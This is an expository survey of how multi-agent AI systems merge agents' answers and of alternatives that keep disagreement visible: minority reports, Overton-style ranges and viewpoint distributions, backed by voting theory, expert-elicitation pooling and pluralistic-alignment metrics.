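# Minority reports, ranges of views and distributions as alternatives to a single consensus answer from multi-agent AI

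## Single answers and three ways to report disagreement

A multi-agent AI system gives one question to several AI agents, usually large language models or separate runs of the same model, and combines their answers into one output in a step called the aggregator. The aggregator may count votes, average numbers or use another model to merge the drafts. The output is nearly always a single answer, called the consensus answer, which does not show the user whether the agents agreed or split almost evenly.

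Instead of giving only a single answer, a system can add what the outvoted agents concluded and why, set out every reasonable answer without choosing one, or report how much support each answer has. What these alternatives would add depends on what information the usual aggregators discard.

### How several answers become one

The simplest aggregator is a majority vote over answers that the agents produce without seeing each other's work. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the best-known version for a single model that they ran many times. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning before answering, and they sampled 40 outputs with some randomness in the choice of words. A parser pulled the final answer out of each output, and the most frequent answer won:

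$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer in the $i$-th of $m$ outputs, and the bracket equals 1 when $a_i = a$ and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the method as a current technique and explains why it works. If a model is right more than half the time, the majority of many independent samples is almost certain to be right. Even a model that is right 30 per cent of the time can win the vote, provided that its wrong answers scatter over many values. (If they pile up on one value instead, more votes only make the error look firmer.)

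The vote discards the reasoning, so three samples that reach an answer by sound derivations count the same as three that share one mistake. It also discards the count, even though Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winner tracked accuracy closely, and proposed low agreement as a sign of model uncertainty. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the procedure as a Monte Carlo estimate, an estimate by repeated random sampling, of the whole distribution of answers that the model would give. The vote reports only the most common answer in that distribution. The method also needs a fixed set of possible answers. That suits arithmetic, but advice has to be reduced to "yes" or "no" before it can be counted, which removes conditions such as "yes, for patients over 60".

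In multi-agent debate, the agents read one another's answers before the system settles on one. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had three copies of a ChatGPT model answer separately, then showed each copy the others' responses and asked for an updated answer. On arithmetic problems, debate got 81.8 per cent of answers right, against 69.0 for a majority vote and 67.0 for a single agent. In one example, the agents had to find the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed 225. Another worked out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading that solution, the first agent changed its answer to 560, with an error in the number of emeralds, and then to 595. Its original answer was simply a mistake,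 so a minority report would not have been useful here.

But the agents converged almost every time, and Du and colleagues called them relatively "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback. When the agents wrote biographies of computer scientists, facts they disagreed on tended to drop out of the text. This removes made-up claims, but it could also remove a true fact that only one agent had produced.

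Some debates do not converge, so the designer needs a rule for choosing the final answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) and *CortexDebate* (2025) both take a majority vote, and *CortexDebate* scores the result as incorrect if every agent ends with a different answer. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a scheme that draws at random from the remaining answers if there is no majority at the round limit. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) leaves the decision to a judge model, which reads the debaters' arguments but not their private reasoning. Other systems weight each vote by the agent's stated confidence. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites a comparison in which this did slightly better than a plain vote after researchers calibrated the confidence figures. Someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell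 a unanimous result from a random draw.

Debate also overwrites the agents' first, independent answers. Five agents that begin split 3 to 2 may finish 5 to 0, which looks like five independent opinions even though two agents changed their minds. It is unclear whether debate improves much on a vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five agents on seven benchmarks. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the first answers averaged 76.9 per cent, the best debate format 73.8 and a single agent 72.1. They also proved that, in a mathematical model of debate, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round, so discussion changes beliefs but does not, on average, move them towards the truth. In that model, agents add up their neighbours' answers and ignore their reasons, so a good argument cannot persuade more than a bad one. The benchmark figures do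 not rest on that assumption, though they conflict with the earlier results of Du and colleagues, who used a different language model and fewer agents.

Counting and debate don't suit long free-form text very well, but a synthesiser model can merge the drafts instead. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges six open models in layers. Each model reads all the drafts from the previous layer, and one model writes the final text. The system scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 judge compares each response with a reference response, against 57.5 for GPT-4o alone. The synthesiser's instructions are to evaluate the drafts critically and merge them into "a single, high-quality response". They don't include counting the drafts on each side or mentioning dissent. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) still uses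 an adapted version of this prompt as a baseline.

Synthesis probably hides the most disagreement. A claim from one draft reads the same as a claim from all six, and the merged answer may be one that no agent gave. Merging can also reduce accuracy. When Choi and colleagues had a central agent merge the answers in every round, average accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B fell to between 65.5 and 66.7 per cent, below that of the single agent. But a synthesiser receives every draft, so a designer who wanted a minority report could begin by changing the prompt.

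In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested how much the decision rule matters by changing only that rule, mostly in debates among three Llama 3 8B agents. They compared four kinds of vote with three rules that required the agents to converge on a shared answer. Voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tasks, although its lead on one of the three test sets was only 0.2 points, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks. Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38, partly because voting could begin only after the third turn.

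### Three formats that keep the disagreement

A minority report is an account of what the dissenting agents concluded and why, delivered with the majority's answer. The system still makes a recommendation, but it also gives the reader the dissenting case in enough detail to examine.

An Overton-style answer sets out all the reasonable positions on a question instead of choosing one. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, applied it to AI. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population hold it. A question can have many reasonable answers,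 and a system that gives only one may be choosing arbitrarily. Presenting them all risks false balance, where a fringe view appears beside a well-supported one as though they were equals. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but note that language models do this poorly.

A viewpoint distribution reports what share of a named population, or of the agents, holds each view. Naming the population matters because 60 per cent of five agents describes five runs of software, not doctors or voters. Sorensen and colleagues point out that it is unclear whose distribution a general-purpose chatbot should match, and for many open-ended questions nobody has collected the data.

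An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A hospital asks five agents whether to adopt a blood test that screens people without symptoms for a cancer. Of every 1,000 people tested, 5 have the cancer, and the test finds 4 of them. It also raises about 50 false alarms, each of which leads to a biopsy. Three agents advise adoption and two advise against it. The consensus answer could read:

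> Adopt the test. It finds four in five cancers early, when treatment works best.

With a minority report, the hospital would receive this:

> The recommendation is to adopt the test because it finds four in five cancers early, when treatment works best. Two of the five agents advise against adoption. They conclude that 4 early diagnoses don't justify 50 unnecessary biopsies, and they note that no trial has yet shown fewer deaths among people who take the test.

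An Overton-style answer would drop the recommendation:

> Several positions are defensible. The hospital could offer the test to everyone, because early treatment may save lives. It could offer the test only to people with a family history of the disease, because a larger share of their positive results will be correct. It could also wait for a trial that measures deaths, because the harm from biopsies is certain but the benefit of testing is not.

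And a viewpoint distribution over the agents would be very short:

> Adopt: 60 per cent of the agents. Do not adopt: 40 per cent.

The Overton-style answer includes an option that none of the five agents chose, testing only people with a family history, and doesn't show that most of them favoured adoption. The distribution shows the majority but gives no reasons. The system would need a survey, or a model that can predict survey results, to report what share of the hospital's patients would want the test. Adding shares of support to an Overton-style answer would combine two of the formats, and is the remedy Sorensen and colleagues propose for false balance.

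### Where a disagreement comes from

A 3 to 2 vote can arise in very different ways. One of the agents may have made an error. For example, an agent in the majority may have taken the false-alarm rate among healthy people as 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent, and so expected 5 needless biopsies instead of 50. Redoing the multiplication exposes the mistake, and with the right figure that agent may change sides, which would reverse the result.

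The agents may instead have worked from different evidence. For example, one dissenter may have retrieved a recent trial that the others never saw. The remedy is to give every agent the same documents and ask again. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect support for this in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They compared teams of agents with and without access to retrieved documents on questions that require facts from several sources, and retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. This shows that missing evidence accounts for many errors, but because they measured wrong answers rather than disagreement, we can't tell how many split votes would disappear.

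Checking can in principle resolve a disagreement caused by an error or a gap in the evidence, because both sides would accept the relevant fact once they had it. In practice, the trial that would supply that fact may not have been run yet, or the check may take more time or money than the decision justifies.

Disagreement that arises because agents read the question differently needs another remedy. Some agents may take "adopt" to mean testing every adult patient, others to mean offering the test to people at high risk. The hospital can settle this by stating which it meant, but no calculation can. Discussion among the agents sometimes helps too. Pitre and colleagues found that agents corrected a simple misreading fairly easily, but a wrong framing of the problem tended to last once the group had adopted it. Such framing persisted in 60 per cent of failed debates and 8 per cent of successful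 ones.

Finally, the agents may accept every figure, read the question the same way and still disagree because their values lead them to weigh 4 early diagnoses against 50 needless biopsies differently. Another trial could establish how often a biopsy causes complications, which might narrow the gap, since people who seem to differ in values often differ partly about facts. But no trial can establish how many needless biopsies one early diagnosis is worth. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, both recommendations may be reasonable without either being correct. Researchers who study failure in AI teams mostly cannot detect this kind of disagreement. Pitre and colleagues drew their failures from debates that ended in the wrong answer, and identifying a wrong answer requires an answer key, even on the ethics benchmark they included.

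Neither a bare count nor a consensus answer shows which of these sources of disagreement is at work. A minority report gives reasons that might help a reader identify the source, but it is harder to say whether the reader is then better off. If the hospital's medical director learns that the agents split over how to weigh a needless biopsy, she discovers a choice that the system had made for her in its consensus answer. But if the split came from a misplaced decimal point, she has to look for an error that a second calculation inside the system could have caught, and she may well miss it. The time, effort and skill needed to turn a divided report into a decision make up the burden of resolution. For all three formats, the question is whether seeing the disagreement helps the person deciding or only leaves them with the work of resolving it.

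## What a vote split is worth when a question has a right answer

Some questions have a right answer even if nobody can look it up at the time, such as whether two drugs interact dangerously. When agents split on such a question, one side is wrong, so the user has no reason to hear the dissenters out for the sake of fairness. But the vote count can still matter, because it affects how likely the majority is to be wrong.

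### Larger panels are more accurate and more often divided

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter picks the correct answer with the same probability $p$ and that the voters are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes nobody else's mistake more or less likely. If $p$ is above one half, larger panels are more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability of one approaches 1 as the panel grows. If $p$ is below one half, that probability approaches 0. With $p = 0.7$, the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time on a panel of three, 83.7 per cent on a panel of five and 93.8 per cent on a panel of thirteen.

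The theorem concerns only whether the majority is right, which the user can't observe. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, asked how often the user of such a panel will see it divided. They define "visible dissent" as a split with at least two votes on each side, since one adviser's slip is enough to explain a lone dissenting vote. For $K$ advisers, with $q = 1 - p$, its probability is

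$$P_{\text{vis}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp + q) - p^{K-1}(Kq + p)$$

The first term subtracted is the probability that at most one adviser is right, and the second is the probability that at most one is wrong. Both shrink towards zero as $K$ grows, so a large enough panel will almost certainly split, however good its members are. Twenty advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time produce a correct majority in more than 99.999 per cent of cases, but still split visibly in about 61 per cent. The minority's share also settles near $q$. If advisers are right 70 per cent of the time, about 30 per cent of a large panel will usually dissent, even when every adviser is performing as expected.

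As advisers are added, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain, but at different speeds. If each adviser is right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q = 1 - p$, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly $\sqrt{4pq}$ and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly $p$. The two factors are equal at $p = 0.8$. At $p = 0.7$ they are 0.92 and 0.70, so near-unanimity becomes rare faster than a wrong majority does, and a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that a split first becomes at least as likely as a correct majority with 6 advisers at an accuracy of 0.6, with 14 at 0.7 and with 32 at 0.75. At 0.8 or above, a split is always less likely than a correct majority.

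This crossing is easy to overinterpret. With 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the panel splits in 95.3 per cent of cases, its majority is right in 93.8 per cent, and both happen in 89 per cent. The majority also keeps improving beyond 14 advisers. Sasahara and colleagues offer the crossing as a reference point for experiments on how to present votes, not as a point where systems should start or stop showing them. I think the baseline matters more in practice, because a 10 to 4 vote is an ordinary result from a good panel of this size, and a user who doesn't know that might take it for a malfunction.

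### From a count to a decision

Once the votes are in, what matters is the margin $d$, the number of votes by which the majority leads. Each vote for one answer cancels a vote for the other, which leaves $d$ unopposed votes, and the probability that the majority is right becomes

$$P(\text{majority right} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + (q/p)^d}$$

Suppose five independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time. The user can either act on the majority's answer immediately and lose 100 if it is wrong, or first pay 10 for a check that always reveals the truth.

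| Vote | How often it occurs | Majority is right | Expected cost of acting at once | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 98.6% | 1.4 | Act |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 92.7% | 7.3 | Act |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 70.0% | 30.0 | Check |
| Count unknown | – | 83.7% | 16.3 | Check |

A user who knows only the majority's answer should always check, at a cost of 10. A user who knows the count should check only after a 3 to 2 vote, where the majority is no more reliable than a single adviser. This policy has an expected cost of about 7.5, so knowing the split is worth about 2.5 per decision, less the cost of reading and understanding it.

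That value depends heavily on the cost of a check. If a check costs less than 1.4, the user should check even after a unanimous vote, and if it costs more than 30, the user should never check. In both cases the count is worth nothing because it doesn't change the decision. The count is worth most, about 6 per decision, when a check costs 16.3. At that cost, a user who knows only the majority's answer would do equally well by checking or not checking.

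A system that knows both costs can apply the rule itself, running the check after every 3 to 2 vote and giving the user a single answer without a vote count. Disclosing the split matters most when only the user knows how much an error would cost. For someone settling a pub quiz, an error might cost 20 on the same scale, and no split in the table would justify a check. For a pharmacist, an error might cost 1,000, and even the 1.4 per cent risk after a unanimous vote would justify one.

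The user should sometimes act on the minority's answer. Suppose that no check is available, that taking two drugs that interact does 300 units of harm, and that avoiding a safe combination does 10. Four agents judge the combination safe and one judges it dangerous. If both answers were equally likely before the vote, the chance of danger after it is 7.3 per cent. The expected harm is then about 22 units from taking the drugs and about 9 from avoiding them. A consensus answer of "safe" would be right 93 times in 100 but would still lead to the worse decision. Sasahara and colleagues make an exception for such cases in their advice on presentation, saying that a warning of a potentially serious risk should stay visible even when the system gives a reconciled answer.

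The margin formula also implies that the majority's percentage alone does not determine how likely it is to be right. A 3 to 2 vote and a 30 to 20 vote both give the majority 60 per cent, but in this model the first majority is right 70 per cent of the time and the second 99.98 per cent. A viewpoint distribution over agents therefore needs to include the number of agents, and even then an answer's share of the vote is not its probability of being right.

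These calculations assume that accuracy is the same on every question, which is rarely true. Sasahara and colleagues consider a mixture of questions, half hard (adviser accuracy 0.51) and half easy (0.89). The average accuracy is still 0.7, but a panel of five is much more likely to split 3 to 2 on a hard question, so a 3 to 2 majority is right only 56 per cent of the time. A 4 to 1 majority is right 78 per cent of the time, so the user in the example should now check after that vote too. The count is still worth about 1.7 per decision if the user adjusts the rule.

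Users may also have good reason to favour one answer before they see any votes. If only one drug pair in a hundred interacts dangerously, a 4 to 1 vote for "dangerous" raises the probability of danger to about 11 per cent, not 93. A vote count includes neither the base rate nor the advisers' accuracy, so in a real system someone has to supply both.

### What an average of forecasts hides

When agents give probabilities or quantities instead of verdicts, there is no majority, so their answers are usually averaged. If one agent puts the chance of an interaction at 10 per cent and another at 90 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, the same as if both had estimated 50 per cent. But if both estimate 50 per cent, neither has found anything that favours one answer. If they estimate 10 and 90 per cent, each has apparently found something strong, or one of them has made a mistake, and comparing their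 sources would be an obvious next step. Someone who sees only the average wouldn't know to do this.

The same thing happens with whole probability distributions. The standard method is the linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' distributions:

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i F_i(x)$$

Here $F_i(x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives to the quantity being at most $x$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With equal weights, the pool's variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement widens the pooled distribution. But the pool's spread alone doesn't show whether the experts are confident and far apart or all uncertain.

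Some analysts average quantiles instead, which hides disagreement more thoroughly. Suppose one expert is 90 per cent sure that a project will cost between 10 and 20 million, and another is 90 per cent sure that it will cost between 80 and 90 million. Averaging the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives 45 to 55 million, which both experts think very unlikely. If both experts' distributions are bell-shaped, a linear pool gives roughly 11 to 89 million. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proved that the variance of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. He also compared the methods on 49 studies in which experts had answered some questions with known answers. A statistical test at the 5 per cent level rejected the quantile average as inaccurate in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in 2.

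Practitioners of expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for probability distributions when data are lacking, have long disagreed about whether to pool the judgements of divided experts. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, thinks it is generally better to show the range of judgements. He argues that a combined distribution may represent nobody's view if the experts rely on very different models of the underlying science. He also notes that organisers usually choose experts to cover the main schools of thought, not as a representative sample of the field. The number of experts on each side then partly reflects the organiser's choices. The same is true of AI panels, where a designer who gives three of five agents similar instructions has partly decided the vote.

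Morgan is firmest about models with non-linear formulas. He says analysts should definitely not combine the experts' distributions before running such a model. For example, suppose a model multiplies two inputs, which one expert estimates at 2 and 10 and another at 10 and 2. Both experts expect a result of 20, but averaging their estimates for each input first gives 6 and 6, and a result of 36.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the main alternative, which pools the experts' answers but gives more weight to experts who perform better. His method, the Classical Model, adds calibration questions to the survey. The experts don't know the answers when they respond, but the analyst knows them or will learn them later. The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy (whether the true values fall inside the expert's stated ranges about as often as they should) and informativeness (how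 narrow those ranges are). The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, and experts below a threshold for accuracy get none.

The best argument for this method is how much experts differ in reliability. The test for statistical accuracy rejected about three in four of the 530 experts in the 49 studies. In *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) shuffled experts between panels at random and found that luck could not explain the differences in performance. Displaying the full range of views would give a badly overconfident expert as much space as a reliable one, and leave the reader to work out which is which.

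It is less clear how well the weights predict performance on new questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, raised this doubt and asked whether the scoring encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly. In a preliminary analysis of 14 studies, he left out one calibration question at a time and predicted it with weights calculated from the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the studies, which chance could explain. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, object that this test is biased against performance weighting, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises the expert's weight for that question.

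Colson and Cooke ran their own test on 33 studies, using 80 per cent of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 of the studies. Its statistical accuracy was only about three quarters as high, but its much narrower distributions more than made up for this in the combined score. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a user weighs a narrower forecast against a greater risk that the truth falls outside it.

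Morgan and Cooke have partly different uses in mind. A minister choosing a policy can look at five curves, but a computer model often needs a single input. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* makes this point about cost-effectiveness studies in medicine, where running each expert's view through the model separately can be burdensome and creates more scenarios for a decision-maker to read. An analyst can also combine the views and show their range. The European Food Safety Authority (2023), in *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health*, took an unweighted average of its experts' judgements on bisphenol A, a chemical used in food packaging, and also drew an envelope around the highest and lowest of them. For AI agents, the evidence on performance weighting suggests that a panel report should include each agent's record on similar questions, if there is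 one. A user could then discount a dissenter with a poor record and still notice one with a good record.

### When the majority's reasons contradict its verdict

Voting can also produce an answer that doesn't follow from the group's reasons. Suppose a patient should receive a drug only if the diagnosis is confirmed and the patient's kidneys can tolerate it. Three agents review the case.

| | Diagnosis confirmed? | Kidneys can tolerate it? | Give the drug? |
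|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by accepting both conditions and rejecting the treatment that follows from them. Philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who named this problem the discursive dilemma, proved in 2002 that it also affects procedures other than simple majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, treats all members equally and decides every proposition by the same rule.

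A designer has to give up one of these requirements, usually the last. The agents can vote on each condition, with the verdict derived from the results, which here means giving the drug. Or they can vote on the verdict directly, which here means withholding it. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If both conditions hold, voting on the conditions reaches the right verdict 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48.5 per cent for voting on the verdict. If exactly one condition fails, voting on the conditions is right 83.1 per cent of the time and voting on the verdict 88.6 per cent. Voting on the verdict is more cautious because an agent who doubts either condition votes no. That may be better for a dangerous drug and worse for a treatment the patient urgently needs.

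Neither the 2 to 1 vote against treatment nor the consensus answer shows any of this. A synthesiser that merges the three drafts might well affirm both conditions and then advise against the drug. A minority report from Agent A would help, because A is outvoted on the verdict but is the only agent whose reasons all have majority support. The doctor would learn still more from the votes on each condition, because they show that B and C object for different reasons. One test of kidney function and one review of the diagnosis would settle the matter.

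### Agents that make the same mistake

We have assumed so far that the agents err independently. Real AI agents often share training data or are copies of one model, so they tend to fail on the same questions. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* lists dependence between forecasters among the main obstacles to combining their forecasts, because advice from highly correlated sources is unlikely to add accuracy. Sasahara and colleagues cite an audit in which nine leading models judged other models' output and together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

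In their simulations, correlation between advisers made visible dissent rarer and unanimous error much more common. Each panel had 14 advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, whose answers depended partly on a shared random factor. When the advisers were independent, the panels split on about 95 per cent of questions and were unanimously wrong about once in 20 million. When the correlation in the underlying factor was 0.2, they split on 82.5 per cent and were unanimously wrong about once in 2,000. At 0.5, the figures were 63 per cent and once in 66, though the user would see the same 14 to 0 vote in each case of unanimous error.

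In a small panel, correlation can make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a divided one. Suppose that on 20 per cent of questions the same five advisers all copy a single source, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Copied answers are always unanimous, so they make 5 to 0 votes less reliable without affecting the reliability of divided votes. A unanimous majority is now right 81.6 per cent of the time, down from 98.6, while a 4 to 1 majority is still right 92.7 per cent of the time. This pattern depends on either all the advisers copying or none of them. With looser forms of dependence, a 4 to 1 vote would lose some of its value too.

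A system can look for dependence by recording the votes before it combines them. Sasahara and colleagues use "dissent deficit" for the amount by which a panel splits less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would. They treat it as evidence of shared error once the analyst has allowed for easy questions and differences in skill. This evidence can be misleading, since they also construct a correlated panel of four that splits more often than an independent one, and a correlated panel of three whose majority is slightly more accurate than an independent panel's.

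Repeated samples from a single model on one question are independent if the prompt and settings stay fixed, so the formula for visible dissent holds exactly. But the model may be right on that question only 30 per cent of the time. Five samples will then be unanimous in 17 per cent of cases, as often as when the model is right 70 per cent of the time, but the unanimous answer will be wrong 98.6 per cent of the time. The formula gives the same result when $p$ and $q$ are swapped, so the user can't tell from the pattern of agreement which case applies. Agreement among samples measures how consistent a model is, and whether consistency indicates accuracy depends on the model's record with similar questions. Neither this formula nor the margin formula applies to votes cast after a debate, because those votes are no longer independent.

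### Why extra information can still do harm

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a result about when one source of information is better than another. If a person can reproduce report A from report B by discarding details or adding random noise, then someone who makes the best possible use of what they know will do at least as well with B as with A, whatever decision they face. They can always ignore the extra detail in B and decide as they would have with A. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if B is at least as good as A for every decision, then A can be reproduced from B in this way.

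Anyone who has the vote count can work out the majority's answer, so by Blackwell's theorem the count is at least as useful to an ideal decision-maker as the answer alone. The theorem doesn't rank all the formats, though. A reader can't reconstruct the dissenters' reasons from a count of 3 to 2, or work out the count from a minority report that doesn't mention numbers. Which of the two is more useful depends on the decision. A report that includes both is at least as useful as either alone to a reader who has unlimited time and never misreads it.

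When the five advisers sometimes copy a shared source, seeing the vote count helps a user who knows about the copying but can hurt one who doesn't. An error still costs 100 and a check 10. A user who sees only the majority's answer always checks, at a cost of 10. A user who sees the count and knows about the copying checks after votes of 5 to 0 and 3 to 2 but acts without checking after 4 to 1, which lowers the average cost to about 9.2. A user who sees the count but assumes that the advisers are independent follows the earlier rule and acts on every unanimous vote, at an average cost of about 12.0, which is higher than if they had not seen the count.

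Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which participants often made this mistake, treating correlated signals as independent. Users could also make the opposite error, seeing an ordinary split and abandoning a majority they should have followed. As one remedy to test, Sasahara and colleagues propose showing the count with an estimate of how likely the majority is to be right given that count. In the copying example, the user would see "5 to 0, right about 82 per cent of the time", and could weigh that against how serious an error would be without knowing anything about correlation. To produce that figure, the system would need a record of past votes on comparable questions, with the correct answers.

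## Sets, shares and slates for questions without one right answer

The formulas for vote splits all use the probability that an adviser is right. Questions about values have no such probability, and whether a city should expand its car-free streets is partly a question about values. For such questions, a system can try to report every reasonable answer, or how many people hold each one. Researchers have defined both aims exactly, so it is possible to check whether an answer meets them.

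### Defining the range and the shares

Sorensen and colleagues start from the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all pairs of a question and a reasonable answer to it. For a question $x$ with possible answers $\mathcal{Y}$, the Overton window is

$$W(x) = \{y \in \mathcal{Y} : (x, y) \in \mathcal{R}\}$$

A response is "Overton-pluralistic" if it contains every answer in $W(x)$, either as a list or as one text that combines them. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output equals $W(x)$ for every question, so it must include every reasonable answer and no unreasonable ones.

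The definition for shares needs a population $G$. A model $M$ is "distributionally pluralistic" with respect to $G$ if it is as likely to give each answer as the members of $G$ are:

$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } y$$

This definition describes how often a model gives each answer, not what any one user reads. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the question of car-free streets as an illustration. Suppose 60 per cent of residents want to expand the streets broadly, 25 per cent want to expand them with exemptions, and 15 per cent want to keep current access for cars. A model can satisfy the definition by sampling, which means giving each user one view drawn at random in those proportions. About 15 in every 100 users would then read that the city should keep current access, with no sign that most residents disagree. Two councillors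 who asked the same question would get different advice more than half the time.

The system could instead state the whole distribution to every user. A councillor who knows the shares can imitate the sampler by drawing a view at random, so by Blackwell's theorem the stated distribution is at least as useful to an ideal decision-maker as a single draw. If she had only the sampler, she would have to question it about 100 times to estimate the largest share to within 10 points. Sampling makes more sense when nobody is relying on one answer, as when a researcher simulates respondents to test a draft survey. Sorensen and colleagues point out that sampling will also give users a common but harmful opinion often, unless the designer first limits the model to reasonable answers.

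A stated distribution can be wrong in more than one way. The usual measure of error, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the reported and true shares. The distance is 0.15 if a system reports 60, 40 and 0 per cent for the three views, and also if it reports 75, 15 and 10 per cent. But from the first report, the councillor would conclude that nobody wants to keep current access, when 15 per cent of residents do. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately for missing views.

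### Coverage and validity

An answer that sets out a range of views can leave some out or make some up. Wu and Bodhwani measure the two failures separately. If $\mathcal{O}_H$ is the set of views that people support or regard as defensible, and $\mathcal{O}_M$ is the set in the model's answer, then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|\mathcal{O}_M \cap \mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|\mathcal{O}_M \cap \mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_M|}$$

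Suppose the model lists four positions on the streets: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, charge drivers to enter the centre, and ban cars from the entire city. Residents hold three views, two of which are on the list, so coverage is 2/3 and validity is 1/2. A consensus answer that gave only the majority's view would score 1 on validity and 1/3 on coverage. A model that listed every position it could think of might have high coverage but low validity. An Overton-pluralistic model scores 1 on both.

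These scores depend partly on how one judges whether two differently worded positions are the same view. If the model listed "expand broadly" twice in different words and nobody removed the duplicate, validity would rise from 1/2 to 3/5. The survey's wording also affects the scores. No resident proposed a charge for drivers, but if residents called it defensible when asked, it would join the reference set, and coverage and validity would both become 3/4.

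Coverage also gives every view equal weight, however many people hold it. The model's list omits a view held by 15 per cent of residents. It would have scored the same if it had instead omitted broad expansion, the view held by 60 per cent.

### Choosing a few statements for many people

Complete coverage may take more pages than anyone will read, so a system with room for only a few statements needs a rule for choosing them. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) borrowed one from committee election theory, where large enough groups of like-minded voters are entitled to a seat. Their "slate" is a list of $k$ statements that represents $n$ people. Each statement expresses a whole viewpoint, and $u_i(\alpha)$ is how well statement $\alpha$ captures the view of person $i$.

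A slate $W$ satisfies their condition, balanced justified representation, if there is a way to assign every person $i$ to a statement $\omega(i)$ on it that meets two requirements. Each statement must receive $n/k$ people, rounded up or down. And there must be no group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and threshold $\theta$ for which

$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \ \text{ and } \ u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

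The statement $\alpha$ can be anything that someone could write on the topic, not only what participants submitted.

With 100 residents and four places on the slate, the threshold is 25. If 25 residents would all rate the same statement "excellent", the slate must give at least one of them a statement that he or she rates that highly. A group of 15 has no such guarantee, however strongly its members agree.

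The guarantee to the larger group requires only one of its 25 members to be well served, because the other 24 are too few to have a claim of their own. In a like-minded group of 60, at least 36 must be well served, because 25 dissatisfied members would violate the condition.

The number of places therefore determines which minorities count. If the slate grows to seven statements, the threshold falls to 14.3 and the group of 15 gains a claim to a place. Even with four places, a threshold below 25 is defensible. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) considers values between $1/k$ and $1/(k+1)$ of the population, which here means between 25 and 20 per cent. The lower figure can be justified because at most four separate groups can each exceed 20 per cent.

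Fish and colleagues build the slate in rounds, using a language model to predict how a person would rate a statement and to write statements that a large enough group would rate highly. With 100 people and four places on the slate, each round scores a statement by the lowest rating among its 25 strongest supporters. The process looks for the statement with the highest score, adds it to the slate, sets those 25 people aside and repeats the search among the rest.

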